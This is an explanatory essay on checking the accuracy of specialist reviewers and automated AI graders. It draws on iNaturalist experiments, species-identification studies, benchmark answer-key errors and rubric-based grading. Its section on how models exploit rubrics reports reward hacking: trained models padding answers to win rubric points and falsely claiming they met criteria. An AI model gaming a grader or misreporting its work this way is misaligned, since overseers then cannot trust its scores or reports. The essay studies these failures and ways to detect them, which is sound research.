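iNaturalist ran a fifth round in December 2025. The results are on a page of its blog, *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (Loarie, 2026). This time only 91% of Research Grade records were correct, but only 1% were wrong, and the other 8% were uncertain. iNaturalist had contacted about 1,000 fewer people than before, so more records went unchecked. Of the records that got a clear verdict, about 98.5% were correct.

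The average mostly reflects common, easily recognised species such as mallards and monarch butterflies. Rarer or more difficult groups appear to do worse, though the samples are small.

| Research Grade records | Rounds | Share correct | 95% range | Records checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | First two | 96% | 94–97% | 1,109 |
| Common European fungi | Third | 81% | 68–91% | Not given |
| North American insects with fewer than 100 records per species | First five | 76% | 64–85% | 74 |
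| African insects with fewer than 1,000 records per species | First two | 60% | 15–95% | 5 |

Some of the 24% of rare North American insect records that weren't counted as correct were uncertain rather than wrong. The five rounds covered more than 18,600 Research Grade records but included only 74 of rare North American insects. After four rounds, iNaturalist concluded that it would probably have to sample rare species deliberately to get reliable estimates.

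A sixth round followed in 2026. Users in the forum thread *Accuracy Experiment* noticed that identifications of species and groups with 100 or fewer records were again the least likely to be correct. One warned that "uncertain" can be misleading. Some frequent identifiers of a species had confirmed only the genus, because the photograph showed a subspecies that didn't live in their area.

Another weakness is that validators could see the existing names. Loarie argued that a blind test is needed to measure the validators' skill but not the accuracy of the records, provided that the validators are qualified. That is true only if they never accept a plausible name they can't confirm. If 4% of records were wrong and validators accepted half of those, the measured error rate would be 2%.

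iNaturalist pointed out that validators disagreed with each other on only 1.6% of records in the first round and 1.2% in the second. But they could also see each other's answers, so this isn't strong evidence that they were right. One user proposed a better test, in which some people would identify a set of difficult records with the earlier names hidden and others would identify the same records with the names visible. The difference would show how much the names influence people.

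In a separate study, Thomas Mesaglio and colleagues asked 50 experts they had recruited themselves to examine plant records from three national parks in Western Australia. According to Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia*, 97% of Research Grade records were accurate, compared with 88% of those that still needed confirmation. Of the wrong names, 83% were still in the right genus.

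The worst results came from *Geleznowia*, a genus of shrubs, where 28.9% of names were wrong. Until 2020 botanists recognised only one species in the genus, so anyone who could identify the genus could name the species. They now recognise seven in Western Australia. Many of the people who gave the old name may have been right at the time.

### Testing the specialists

These experiments treat the specialists' answers as correct. The few studies that have tested specialists suggest this is risky, especially when the specialists have little evidence to look at.

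Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2016), in *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, showed people 20 pairs of bumblebee pictures and asked whether each pair showed one species or two. The seven experts, who came from a bumblebee conservation charity, could name about 21 species on average, while the 40 non-experts could name fewer than one. Yet all the groups got between 54% and 57% right, when guessing would have given 50%.

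The experts answered "don't know" 11% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the non-experts. When they gave a definite answer, they were right about 63% of the time, against roughly 57% for the non-experts, although with only seven experts this difference could easily be chance. They were also more consistent when they saw the same pair three times.

Consistency didn't guarantee accuracy. Across all participants, 42% of decisions were right all three times and 27% were wrong all three times. A developer who repeats questions to find careless reviewers would catch people who change their minds but miss someone who makes the same mistake every time.

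The test was artificially hard. The pictures were drawings from two field guides, and different artists had drawn the same species differently. An expert identifying a real bee would also know the place and date, could watch the bee's behaviour, and might have a specimen and a microscope. So the study is a poor measure of how well these experts identify real bees, but it does suggest that much of their advantage depends on having the right evidence. Similarly, a virologist who sees only a model's paragraph may be much less useful than one who can also look at the data and papers behind it.

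The second study used real photographs. In Britain, anyone who surveys great crested newts needs a licence because the species is legally protected. Applicants supply a reference from an existing licence holder and don't take an identification test. Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2018), in *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images*, asked 17 licence holders to sort 80 photographs of four newt species.

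The participants named 82.7% correctly on average, but individual scores ranged from 43.8% to 93.8%. How they rated their own ability didn't predict their score. People with more years of experience tended to do better, but the link wasn't statistically significant. With only 17 people, the results are compatible with anything from no link to quite a strong one. Experience may therefore still help a developer choose experts, but it is a poor substitute for testing them.

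The lowest score also shows how easily a test score can be misleading. That person put 33 of the 80 photographs in a "don't know" pile and named 35 of the other 47 correctly, or 74%. Counting "don't know" as wrong lowers the score to 44%, worse than a coin flip, but the same person would be reasonably useful as a reviewer who may decline a case.

All 17 surveyors agreed with the expected name on only 22.5% of the photographs. They did best on great crested newts, at 96%, and worst on palmate newts, at 69%. They never all agreed on a name other than the expected one. Asking several of them would therefore have shown which photographs were difficult, while a single confident answer would not.

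### Errors in the answer key

The newt study took its correct answers from website labels, some of which may have been wrong. The same problem affects the tests that developers use to measure AI models, even when specialists write the questions.

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, contains about 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in many fields. Later that year FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of their official answers. The exam's organisers then reviewed these subjects themselves and estimated the figure at about 18%.

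One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all matter on the planet. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas, may not behave like a noble element, and doesn't normally count as part of the Earth's matter. A chemist who answered "radon" for these reasons would have received no points.

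The organisers probably made such errors more common by keeping only questions that leading models failed, because a model will nearly always fail a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 100 questions, five of which have wrong official answers, and models correctly answer 80% of the others. The organisers would keep 19 good questions and all five bad ones, so more than a fifth of the questions in the final test would have wrong answers.

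If a developer collects only the cases where a specialist and a model disagree, more of those cases will be the specialist's mistakes as the model improves. A second specialist should review each disagreement before the developer counts it as an error by the model.

### Telling honest disagreement from error

Specialists also disagree when they grade AI outputs directly. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of medical answers. It had more than one physician judge whether an answer met the same criterion, and the physicians often disagreed.

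The rate of agreement gives a rough idea of how accurate people are, even without an answer key. If two physicians each judge a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If they agree 70% of the time, $p$ is about 0.82, so each of them is wrong in nearly one case in five. If they trained together and share some mistaken beliefs, they will agree more often and the formula will overestimate their accuracy. The formula also assumes that every question has a right answer, but some of their disagreement may reflect reasonable differences over how cautious medical advice should be.

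A developer can often separate the two by finding out what each person meant. In iNaturalist's first accuracy experiment, validators gave conflicting verdicts on four Research Grade records. iNaturalist reported that in three of them, one validator confirmed the species while another thought similar species were still possible. These validators may have seen the same features and disagreed only about how certain they should be before naming a species. iNaturalist suggested a common standard of naming the species only if the chance of an alternative was below about 1%.

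Asking specialists for a probability as well as a verdict shows how much they disagree. If one is 97% sure that a statement is true and another is 99% sure, they barely disagree, even though a 99% threshold would give them different verdicts. If one is 95% sure that it is true and the other is 95% sure that it is false, at least one of them is badly mistaken or they are answering different questions.

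The next step is to show each specialist the other's reasons and evidence, without saying who gave them. A specialist who overlooked a wing vein, for example, will usually change their mind. Botany One reported that in the Western Australian study, a few experts corrected names they had given to preserved specimens after seeing field photographs of the same plants on iNaturalist. If both specialists have seen everything and still disagree, the evidence probably doesn't settle the question.

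The developer should treat these results differently. If one specialist made a mistake, the developer can correct the verdict and lower that person's weight slightly. If the disagreement is genuine, a vote would hide it, and training a model on the winning side would teach it to sound certain about something experts dispute. It would be better to record both positions and reward an answer that explains them. If a name was right until botanists split the genus, the developer only needs to attach a date to it.

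### What known-answer tests can show

The most direct way to check a reviewer is to mix in some cases whose answers the developer already knows. Even a short test will reveal someone who isn't paying attention or who knows much less than they said. It can also show where a person's knowledge ends. A beetle specialist who does well on Californian species may do badly on Japanese ones, and the developer can then send that specialist only Californian cases.

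However, short tests can't rank good specialists, because a small number of answers gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. Someone who gets 18 out of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A router needs many marked answers from each expert for the same reason.

Some test cases should have too little evidence for a full answer, such as a photograph from which an expert can identify the genus but not the species. The correct response is to say so. Without such cases, a test rewards people who always name a species, and the developer won't find out whether they can tell when the evidence is insufficient.

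People may also work harder when they know that someone is testing them. A participant in iNaturalist's third experiment made this point about the validators, who knew which records belonged to the experiment and could spend extra time on them. Hidden test cases avoid this problem, but only if they look like the reviewer's normal work. The test for a specialist who checks long answers for false claims should be a long answer that contains one. Someone could pass a multiple-choice quiz on the same facts from memory and still miss the error while reading.

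Experts are hardest to test on the parts of a subject that few other people understand, because those parts have few known answers. If only two people can identify a group of flies from photographs, one of them has to write the test for the other, and they may share a mistake. DNA or a preserved specimen can sometimes supply an independent answer. Otherwise, a developer can test both people on related flies that more specialists know, but has to assume that they are similarly accurate on the species nobody else can check.

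## Turning expert verdicts into automated graders and training data

A developer can train a model on a specialist's verdicts, or use them to build an automated grader that checks answers the specialist never sees. iNaturalist has used identifications as training data for years.

### How iNaturalist retrains its model

iNaturalist trains its computer-vision model on photographs that users have identified. iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?* explains that a species needs at least 60 records and 100 photographs, and that the site uses no more than five photographs from any one record. The records don't have to be Research Grade, but iNaturalist gives priority to those where the community supports the name. If no species in a genus or family qualifies, the site may train the model to recognise the whole group instead.

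The site updates the model every month or two. Loarie reported that the January 2026 version covered 112,613 species and larger groups, 1,178 more than the previous version and about twice as many as in 2022.

Until a species reaches the threshold of 60 records, someone who already knows it has to identify every photograph. Once the model has learned the species, it can suggest the name, other users can confirm the clear photographs, and the specialist can spend more time on something rarer. Identifiers therefore gradually increase the number of species the model can recognise. But people have recorded more than 500,000 species on iNaturalist, and the model covers fewer than a quarter of them. Many of the others may never reach 60 records.

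The threshold can also make the model worse for rare species with a common relative. In September 2019, iNaturalist had about 8,000 records of moth flies, a family of small, hairy flies. Almost 4,000 were of one species, *Clogmia albipunctata*, and no other species in the family had more than 50 photographs. The model could learn *C. albipunctata* very well but could not suggest any other moth fly species.

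Retraining a model on people's identifications spreads their mistakes as well as their knowledge. In the forum thread *North American Sinea ID and the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem*, an identifier described an example involving *Sinea*, a genus of spiny assassin bugs. Early users apparently called spiny insects *Sinea spinipes*, not realising how similar the other species are. The model learned the name and began suggesting it with high confidence for young *Sinea*, most of which nobody can identify to species. Users accepted the suggestions, which gave the model more examples of the same mistake. Another user thought there were too many such records for the few qualified identifiers to correct.

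iNaturalist's own accuracy test may not reveal this kind of error. The site tests each version on Research Grade records that it kept out of training, and iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* put average accuracy at 90.7% in 2024. If the community has confirmed the wrong name, though, the model gets credit for repeating it. Specialists can fix this by correcting enough records, and iNaturalist sometimes removes a species from the model after they do.

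### Writing the expert's knowledge into a rubric

To judge long answers, developers often ask specialists to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. An automated grader then checks which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points.

The largest well-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, typically about 11 per conversation. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians often disagreed with each other, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often as they agreed among themselves.

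Here is how a rubric works, using an invented one for the question "Is my lady beetle *Hippodamia convergens*?" An answer earns five points for saying that related species can have the same pale lines and three for asking where the user found the beetle. It loses two points for calling the lines conclusive. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard formula for turning such points into a score between 0 and 1:

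$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. An answer scores $(5+2)/10 = 0.7$ if it mentions the related species, doesn't ask about the location and doesn't call the lines conclusive.

The grader doesn't need any knowledge of beetles to apply this rubric, because the specialist has supplied the relevant fact. It only has to check whether the answer contains that fact. The grader can apply the same rubric to a thousand models' answers without taking more of the specialist's time. However, the rubric works for only one question, and it doesn't help the grader check anything the specialist left out. If an answer makes forty claims and the rubric covers eight, the other thirty-two may go unchecked.

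Rubrics can also favour a particular style of answer. A newer test, HealthBench Professional, contains 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on it, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. The gap may partly reflect length, since physicians tend to write briefly and a brief answer has fewer chances to meet a long list of criteria, though the model may well have given better answers. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, which should reduce this problem.

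### Using the score to train a model

A developer can also use rubric scores as the reward in training. The model writes several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the model learns something general from a specialist's criteria, its answers to other questions can improve too.

Training a model on expert-written criteria often improves its answers to new prompts, at least within a field. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on 321 prompts with expert-written criteria for following complicated instructions and tested it on 81 others. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30, even though the answers became a third shorter. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because the paper used the same 81 prompts to pick the best version of the model.

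The evidence on transfer to other fields is weaker. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained models to write research plans, using rubrics that a language model had extracted from published papers. Human experts confirmed that the plans for machine-learning research had improved. Plans in other fields also improved, but the judges were frontier models using rubrics. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports gains on HealthBench and leaves other fields for future work.

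None of these experiments trained a model on rubrics for one rare subject and tested it on another. A model trained on the beetle rubric could learn to ask where a user found an animal, which would help with thousands of species, but it couldn't learn how many bristles a particular fly has.

### How models exploit a rubric

Training on a rubric can raise the score without improving the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues separated two causes of this by training a small model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader and once with a stronger one. They then had three frontier models check the points each grader newly awarded during training.

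With the weak grader, the share of newly awarded points that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both graders made similar mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, and they credited answers that only hinted at a point or gave a related idea in place of the right one. Accepting a related idea is especially worrying for rare subjects, where the correct term is often close to a more familiar one.

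Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians. The model trained with the weak grader improved at first, then lost a quarter of its gain as training continued. The model trained with the better grader was still improving when training ended, so the better grader helped the training carry over to new questions.

But a better grader couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without rubrics. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost almost one for factual correctness and three for conciseness.

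The researchers suggest this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% covered errors or other things to avoid. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76% and 22.5%. A specialist can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every false statement it might make. The model therefore gains from adding more material, even if some of it is wrong. The study doesn't prove that this caused the decline. Its judges of quality were also models, so physicians might have chosen differently.

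Models can also learn to claim credit for work they haven't done. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric when the derivation or explanation was missing. The researchers responded by making the grader quote the text that supported each point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. Both methods make existing criteria harder to exploit, but neither can add criteria that the specialist missed.

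### Whether a model can write the rubric

Specialists' time is expensive, so developers would like models to write the rubrics as well. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues did this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) because few expert-written rubrics existed. They used models to turn a reference answer to each medical or science question into 7 to 20 criteria. This works if a good reference answer exists, which is less likely on a rare subject.

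Rubrics written by models miss much of what people consider important. *RubricBench* (2026) found that the best method recovered only 53.8% of the criteria in human-written rubrics, even though it started from general criteria people had chosen. For one impossible programming request, the human rubric rewarded admitting that it couldn't be done, while the model's rubric checked for particular software libraries and so rewarded an answer that only looked complete.

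A model may also identify what to check without giving the right answer. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) tested this on financial research, where a criterion often includes a specific figure. Its expert-guided method reproduced both the criterion and the expert's figure for 41% to 81% of criteria, depending on the test. Other methods named most of the same criteria but left out the figures. For a rare fly, the equivalent would be a rubric that includes a check of the number of bristles but doesn't give the correct number. A specialist could add the number much faster than they could write the whole rubric, so the best use of models here may be to draft rubrics for specialists to complete.

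### From interviews to a calibrated grader

A rubric written for one question can't grade answers to another, so some developers write standards for a whole field. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this and tests it on AI answers about the news.

They start by interviewing senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors, who look at real AI outputs and explain what they notice, what they compare it with and what would change their minds. The interviewers look for reasoning that recurs across experts, so that no single person's opinions become the standard. This took several hundred hours across all the fields they have worked on.

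A small team then turns the transcripts into written standards. For source quality, the grader puts each citation into one of six categories, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and marks whether a state controls the outlet. A formula combines these into a score out of 100. For political neutrality, the standards are a flowchart that starts with the kind of question. For example, if a user explicitly asks for an argument on one side, the model should provide it, and refusing counts as a failure.

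Next, a different group of experts uses the standards to label a set of answers without seeing each other's labels. A senior expert settles disagreements, and the team rewrites any standard that keeps causing them, then leaves the standards fixed. The engineers adjust the grader until its labels match the experts' about as well as the experts' labels match each other, or until it stops improving. They then test it on answers they have held back.

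Goldfarb and colleagues measure agreement between experts with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They measure the grader with F1, which combines the share of the grader's labels that are right with the share of the experts' labels that it finds. F1 also has a maximum of 1.

| What they labelled | Agreement between two experts ($\alpha$) | Grader against the experts' final labels (F1) |
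|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The grader did well, but the two columns use different scales, so 0.97 against 0.69 doesn't mean it beat the experts. The F1 scores also give more weight to common categories. When all six source types count equally, the score falls from 0.81 to 0.75, which suggests the grader was weaker on some of the less common types.

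Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build source graders without expert help. They compared how well each grader picked out the sources that experts considered bad, using Cohen's $\kappa$, another measure that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The expert-guided grader scored 0.79, Codex 0.30 and Claude Code 0.03. If the experts and each grader had marked a fifth of the sources as bad, each grader would have agreed with the experts on 68% of sources by chance. The three scores would correspond to agreement on about 93%, 78% and 69% of sources.

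### What the comparison can support

This is a large gap, but the two agents had a much harder task. They received a short description, some example answers and one chance to revise their work, but none of the experts' labels. Each invented its own five-point scale. Nobody had told them that the definition of a bad source included commercial content, informal content and state-controlled outlets. So the experiment shows that a capable model won't guess a particular panel's definition, but not that hundreds of hours of interviews are necessary.

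A fairer test would give one agent the finished standards and another a hundred labelled examples. If either agent came close to 0.79, a developer could skip much of the process. Goldfarb and colleagues plan further experiments on what the expert input contributes.

They also have a commercial interest in the answer. Robbie Goldfarb co-founded Forum AI, which evaluates AI models with expert panels. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reported that some of these experts are paid and others own part of the company. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but another group should repeat the comparison.

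The grader was also much better at judging individual sources than whole answers. Its average score for an answer's sources had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' average, though the agents did worse, at 0.14 and 0.16. Many answers probably mix good and mediocre sources, so their averages are close together and small errors change their order. A developer could use this grader to find bad citations, but should be cautious about using it to decide which answers a specialist needs to read.

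Two further limits matter more for rare subjects. Goldfarb and colleagues have not yet validated their grader for factual accuracy, which is usually what a specialist has to check, and each new field needs its own experts, standards and topics.

Suppose a grader for one narrow field takes 100 hours of specialists' time to build and saves them ten minutes on each answer. It has to grade 600 answers to make up for the time spent building it. That would take less than two days in a field with 10,000 questions a month, but 60 years for a genus of flies with ten questions a year. Developers should therefore build graders for broad fields and let specialists check answers on the rarest subjects directly.

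### Noticing when a grader has changed

A grader that matches the specialists at first may no longer match them a few months later. The supplier may update the grader's underlying model, the questions may change, or the model being graded may learn to exploit the grader.

Updating a grading model can by itself change its scores a lot. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. In every pair, the newer version was noticeably harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. All 12 models had similar correlations with human graders, but their average scores differed by as much as 219 points, so correlation doesn't measure how harsh a model is.

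Regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays. Using 30 to 100 human-scored essays was enough to correct most of the error that recalibration could remove. Asking the same model to grade an essay several times made its score more stable but no more accurate.

When an automated grader's average score falls, either the answers or the grader may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The grader regularly rescores some of these, mixed in with its normal work. Since those answers never change, a shift in their scores must come from the grader.

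The developer also has to avoid false alarms from checking too often. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, but a developer who repeats it after every new score has many more chances of getting one. In Li's experiments, this common practice raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed.

Li's method instead works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and the bets are fair if nothing has changed. If $W_n$ is the amount after $n$ bets, then

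$$P(W_n \geq 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \leq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is now the acceptable chance of a false alarm. A developer who raises the alarm when the money reaches 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often they check. The method detected an unannounced change of model version in all 60 trials.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that a grader can stop agreeing with people even if the grader doesn't change, because the cases do. Specialists therefore have to check fresh answers as well as a fixed set, which can't show that users have started asking about something new.

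### How often specialists should recheck

Netflix has tried regularly rechecking its automated graders. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes graders for the short messages that tell viewers why they might like a film or programme. The system produced hundreds of thousands of messages a week. Each week, at least three trained people reviewed each message in a sample of about 300, with extra weight on new titles. The team planned to retune any grader that scored more than two standard deviations below the average reviewer on measures such as the share of bad messages caught. No grader scored that low during the five-week trial.

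That rule suits a large pool of reviewers better than a few specialists. If three specialists catch 95%, 80% and 65% of errors, their average is 80% and the standard deviation is 15 points, so a grader that caught only half the errors would still pass. With so few people, setting a minimum score in advance would be better.

The smaller the change a developer wants to detect, the more rechecks it needs. If a grader is normally wrong 5% of the time, a developer needs about 150 random rechecks for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. That is manageable for medicine as a whole, but not for each of thousands of narrow subjects. Pooling the subjects saves work but can hide a problem in one of them. When Li simulated a mild decline in quality within a single topic, a test on the pooled scores never detected it, but separate tests for each topic could.

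A sensible compromise is to recheck the grader after certain events as well as on a schedule. The developer should rescore the fixed answers whenever the grader's model, instructions or rubric changes, since correcting one kind of error can introduce another. When there is a new version of the model being graded, specialists should review its answers afresh, because it may have learned to exploit the rubric. Between these events, the developer can check a small random sample from broad fields, with extra cases from rare subjects. The grader should preferably come from a different developer than the model it grades, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own work to better human work.

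### Errors that nobody wrote a criterion for

All these checks measure whether the grader applies its standards as people would, but they can't show whether the standards are complete if those people follow the same ones. At Netflix, the agreement scores stayed within the accepted range, but Kong and colleagues report that reviewers kept finding problems the scores didn't show. Some messages met every required criterion and still read oddly. Others compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When such a problem recurred, the experts rewrote the guidelines.

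Before seeing the rubric, specialists should read some answers in full and say whether they would accept them. The most useful cases are answers that meet every criterion but that the specialist would still reject. The reason for each rejection can become a new criterion, which the developer can test on older answers.

Adding a grading criterion for an error that an expert finds works well if the same problem comes up again. A missing warning about drug interactions will affect many medical answers, so one new criterion can prevent many errors. On rare subjects, a criterion written for a mistake about one species may never apply again.

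In 2019, the biologist David Alejandro Sánchez Gómez photographed an orchid high in the Colombian Andes and uploaded it to iNaturalist, where at least seven other users also recorded it. A user named Mark Wilson then contacted Sánchez Gómez and suggested describing it as a new species, iNaturalist's blog reported in December 2025. The orchid is now called *Pleurothallis maitamae*, and botanists know it from a single patch of mountain grassland. A 2019 rubric for identifying orchids in this genus could have listed every known species and still omitted this one.

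## Recruiting, paying and keeping enough specialists

All of these methods depend on specialists who are willing to do the work. iNaturalist relies on volunteers, while AI companies usually pay.

### How few people do most of the work

Campbell and colleagues found that the most active 1% of iNaturalist's identifiers, about 2,000 people, made 75% of all identifications up to 2021. On average, each had made about 300 times as many as someone in the other 99%. If 200 of these people stopped, iNaturalist would need about 60,000 ordinary identifiers to make as many identifications, and the replacements might not know the same species.

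A single field can depend on even fewer people. A user in the forum thread *Tools for ID-A-Thons* noted that ten people had made nearly half of one set of identifications, apparently of plants in Oregon.

Far more people photograph wildlife than identify it. In the annual City Nature Challenge, people in hundreds of cities record as much wildlife as they can. Its *CNC 2026 Global Results Infographic* (2026) reports that 106,354 people made just over three million observations and 27,642 people made identifications. That is about 109 observations for each identifier, and only 40% of the observations were Research Grade when the organisers counted them.

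### Why volunteers do it

Callaghan and colleagues gave seven reasons to become an identifier. Some are scientific, such as helping to track invasive species, and others are personal, such as improving one's skills, talking to naturalists around the world and having fun. But the list was an appeal for recruits, so it doesn't measure why people actually identify.

In December 2025 iNaturalist asked its identifiers why they make identifications. Nearly 2,500 people replied, each with at least 2,000 identifications, according to WA Naturalists' Club's *iNaturalist in Action* (2026). The most popular reason, with 1,522 votes, was "To learn and become a better naturalist", followed by ensuring accurate data and giving something back to the community. The most common rating for how much they enjoyed identifying was 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

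The wish to learn may not motivate specialists to check a chatbot's answers. A photograph can show a beetle specialist a colour form or location that nobody has recorded before, but a wrong paragraph about a familiar beetle teaches them only that the model was wrong. AI developers may therefore find it harder to attract volunteers, unless they offer unusual questions or something else that specialists want.

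The survey also covered only people who had made at least 2,000 identifications, so it left out those who gave up before then and some professionals. A participant in iNaturalist's discussion of its AI summaries knew several very knowledgeable identifiers who work in their field but have made fewer than 1,000 identifications on the site.

Even the people who enjoyed the work found parts of it frustrating. They complained most about poor evidence, such as photographs too blurred for anyone to identify the subject. They also felt overwhelmed by the number of records and disliked spending time correcting the computer's suggestions.

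Users added more complaints in iNaturalist's *Blog Post Discussion*, a forum thread about the survey. One identifier received dozens of notifications a day, mostly from people who had agreed with an identification to say thank you. These agreements often make a record Research Grade based on one expert's opinion, and the identifier felt this added to the pressure to be right. Another said photographs sometimes took 30 seconds to load, so they skipped those records.

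An AI developer could avoid most of these problems by sending specialists the evidence along with the answer, filtering out questions that have no answer, and notifying specialists only when somebody disagrees with them. These changes would probably cost much less than finding new specialists.

New identifiers may be getting scarcer. A user in *Blog Post Discussion* calculated from the survey that about 230 respondents had joined in each year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 150 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. But it takes time to make 2,000 identifications, so the figures for recent years would be low even if recruitment hadn't changed.

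### Events that bring in new identifiers

iNaturalist (2026) started its first "ID-a-thon" on 15 December 2025. Over five weeks, it encouraged people who had never identified other users' records to try a different group each week, such as plants or insects, and gave them short guides.

iNaturalist then reported about 5,000 new identifiers and a one-third drop in records labelled "Unknown", according to a user in the forum thread *ID-a-thon Impact*. Others in the thread doubted that the event deserved all the credit. Most users live in the northern hemisphere, where people have more time indoors in January. One had made more than 7,200 identifications in early 2026 without taking part. Another wanted to know how many of the newcomers would still be active in six months or a year.

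If the 5,000 newcomers each do as much as the average identifier outside the top 1%, together they will match about 17 of the most active identifiers. They can also help specialists by doing easier identifications. One participant could rarely name an insect's species but could often move a record from "Unknown" to the right order or family, where experts then found it and identified it further. Another identified a few very common local plants to shorten the queue and left the harder species to experts.

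General raters could similarly label the subject of each flagged AI answer, even if they couldn't judge whether the answer was right.

Inviting specialists to a short event may work better for harder records. The 50 experts who checked plants in three Western Australian national parks also worked through records that still needed a name. Botany One reported that they added more than 5,000 Research Grade identifications, or about 100 each, and that the number of Research Grade records rose by 250%. They also narrowed more than 2,400 vague identifications to a species. People who wouldn't join a permanent rota may agree to a task with a clear subject and an end date.

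### The protest over Google's grant

Volunteers can also stop contributing. On 10 June 2025, iNaturalist announced a $1.5 million grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, to develop generative AI tools for identification. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* reports that users objected to the energy and water that generative AI consumes and expected it to invent false identification tips. Some worried that people would treat its output as authoritative and value taxonomists less. Others said they would delete their accounts.

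In the forum thread *What is this*, a professional insect taxonomist who identifies insects on iNaturalist as an unpaid hobby asked whether experts would still want to help if a program blended their comments and removed their names. The taxonomist found it bleak to think of years of knowledge being "stripped of any human element". Another user compared the dispute to visual artists' complaints about AI, which concern credit, consent and compensation.

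The project had defenders too. One disliked language models and was under pressure at work to help replace their own job with one. But they pointed out that iNaturalist already links each species to its Wikipedia article, where anyone could have added identification tips but few had, so the project would do work the community had left undone. They also argued that people who share their records under an open licence have already made them available to Google, and that deleting an account takes the data away from scientists as well. Another supporter thought AI could save experts from repeatedly making the same correction.

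iNaturalist apologised for how it had communicated the plan. It promised not to give Google special access to users' data, and not to keep the demo if it harmed data quality or had too large an environmental impact. Scott Loarie, its executive director, told users that the demo would not become part of the site if it wasn't helping.

A user who had spoken to the staff passed on their answers, which reassured some people in the thread, but others still planned to leave. The forum's AI feature then summarised the discussion and listed a consistent opponent of the project among the people who welcomed the clarification. The opponent spotted the mistake at once, but a reader who hadn't followed the thread would probably have believed it.

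It's unclear how many people left. Counting deleted accounts would miss those who stayed but did less. One user with almost 24,000 identifications kept their account, but said that an earlier dispute, in 2023, had already led them to identify mainly for people they knew.

iNaturalist went ahead with the demo that summarises experts' comments, but kept it separate from the main site and used comments only from staff and from identifiers who had agreed to take part. It then changed direction. According to a post in the forum thread *Is the iNat directorship taking iNat in the right direction*, its plan for the first half of 2026 was a search system that finds useful identification comments without summarising or altering them. This should meet much of the taxonomist's objection, because readers will see the expert's own words.

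The project affected identifiers' motivation in different ways. One wrote on iNaturalist's forum that every claim about AI being better or faster made them less willing to identify. Another had started repeating accurate comments so that the model would be more likely to learn from them.

### What the paid market can supply

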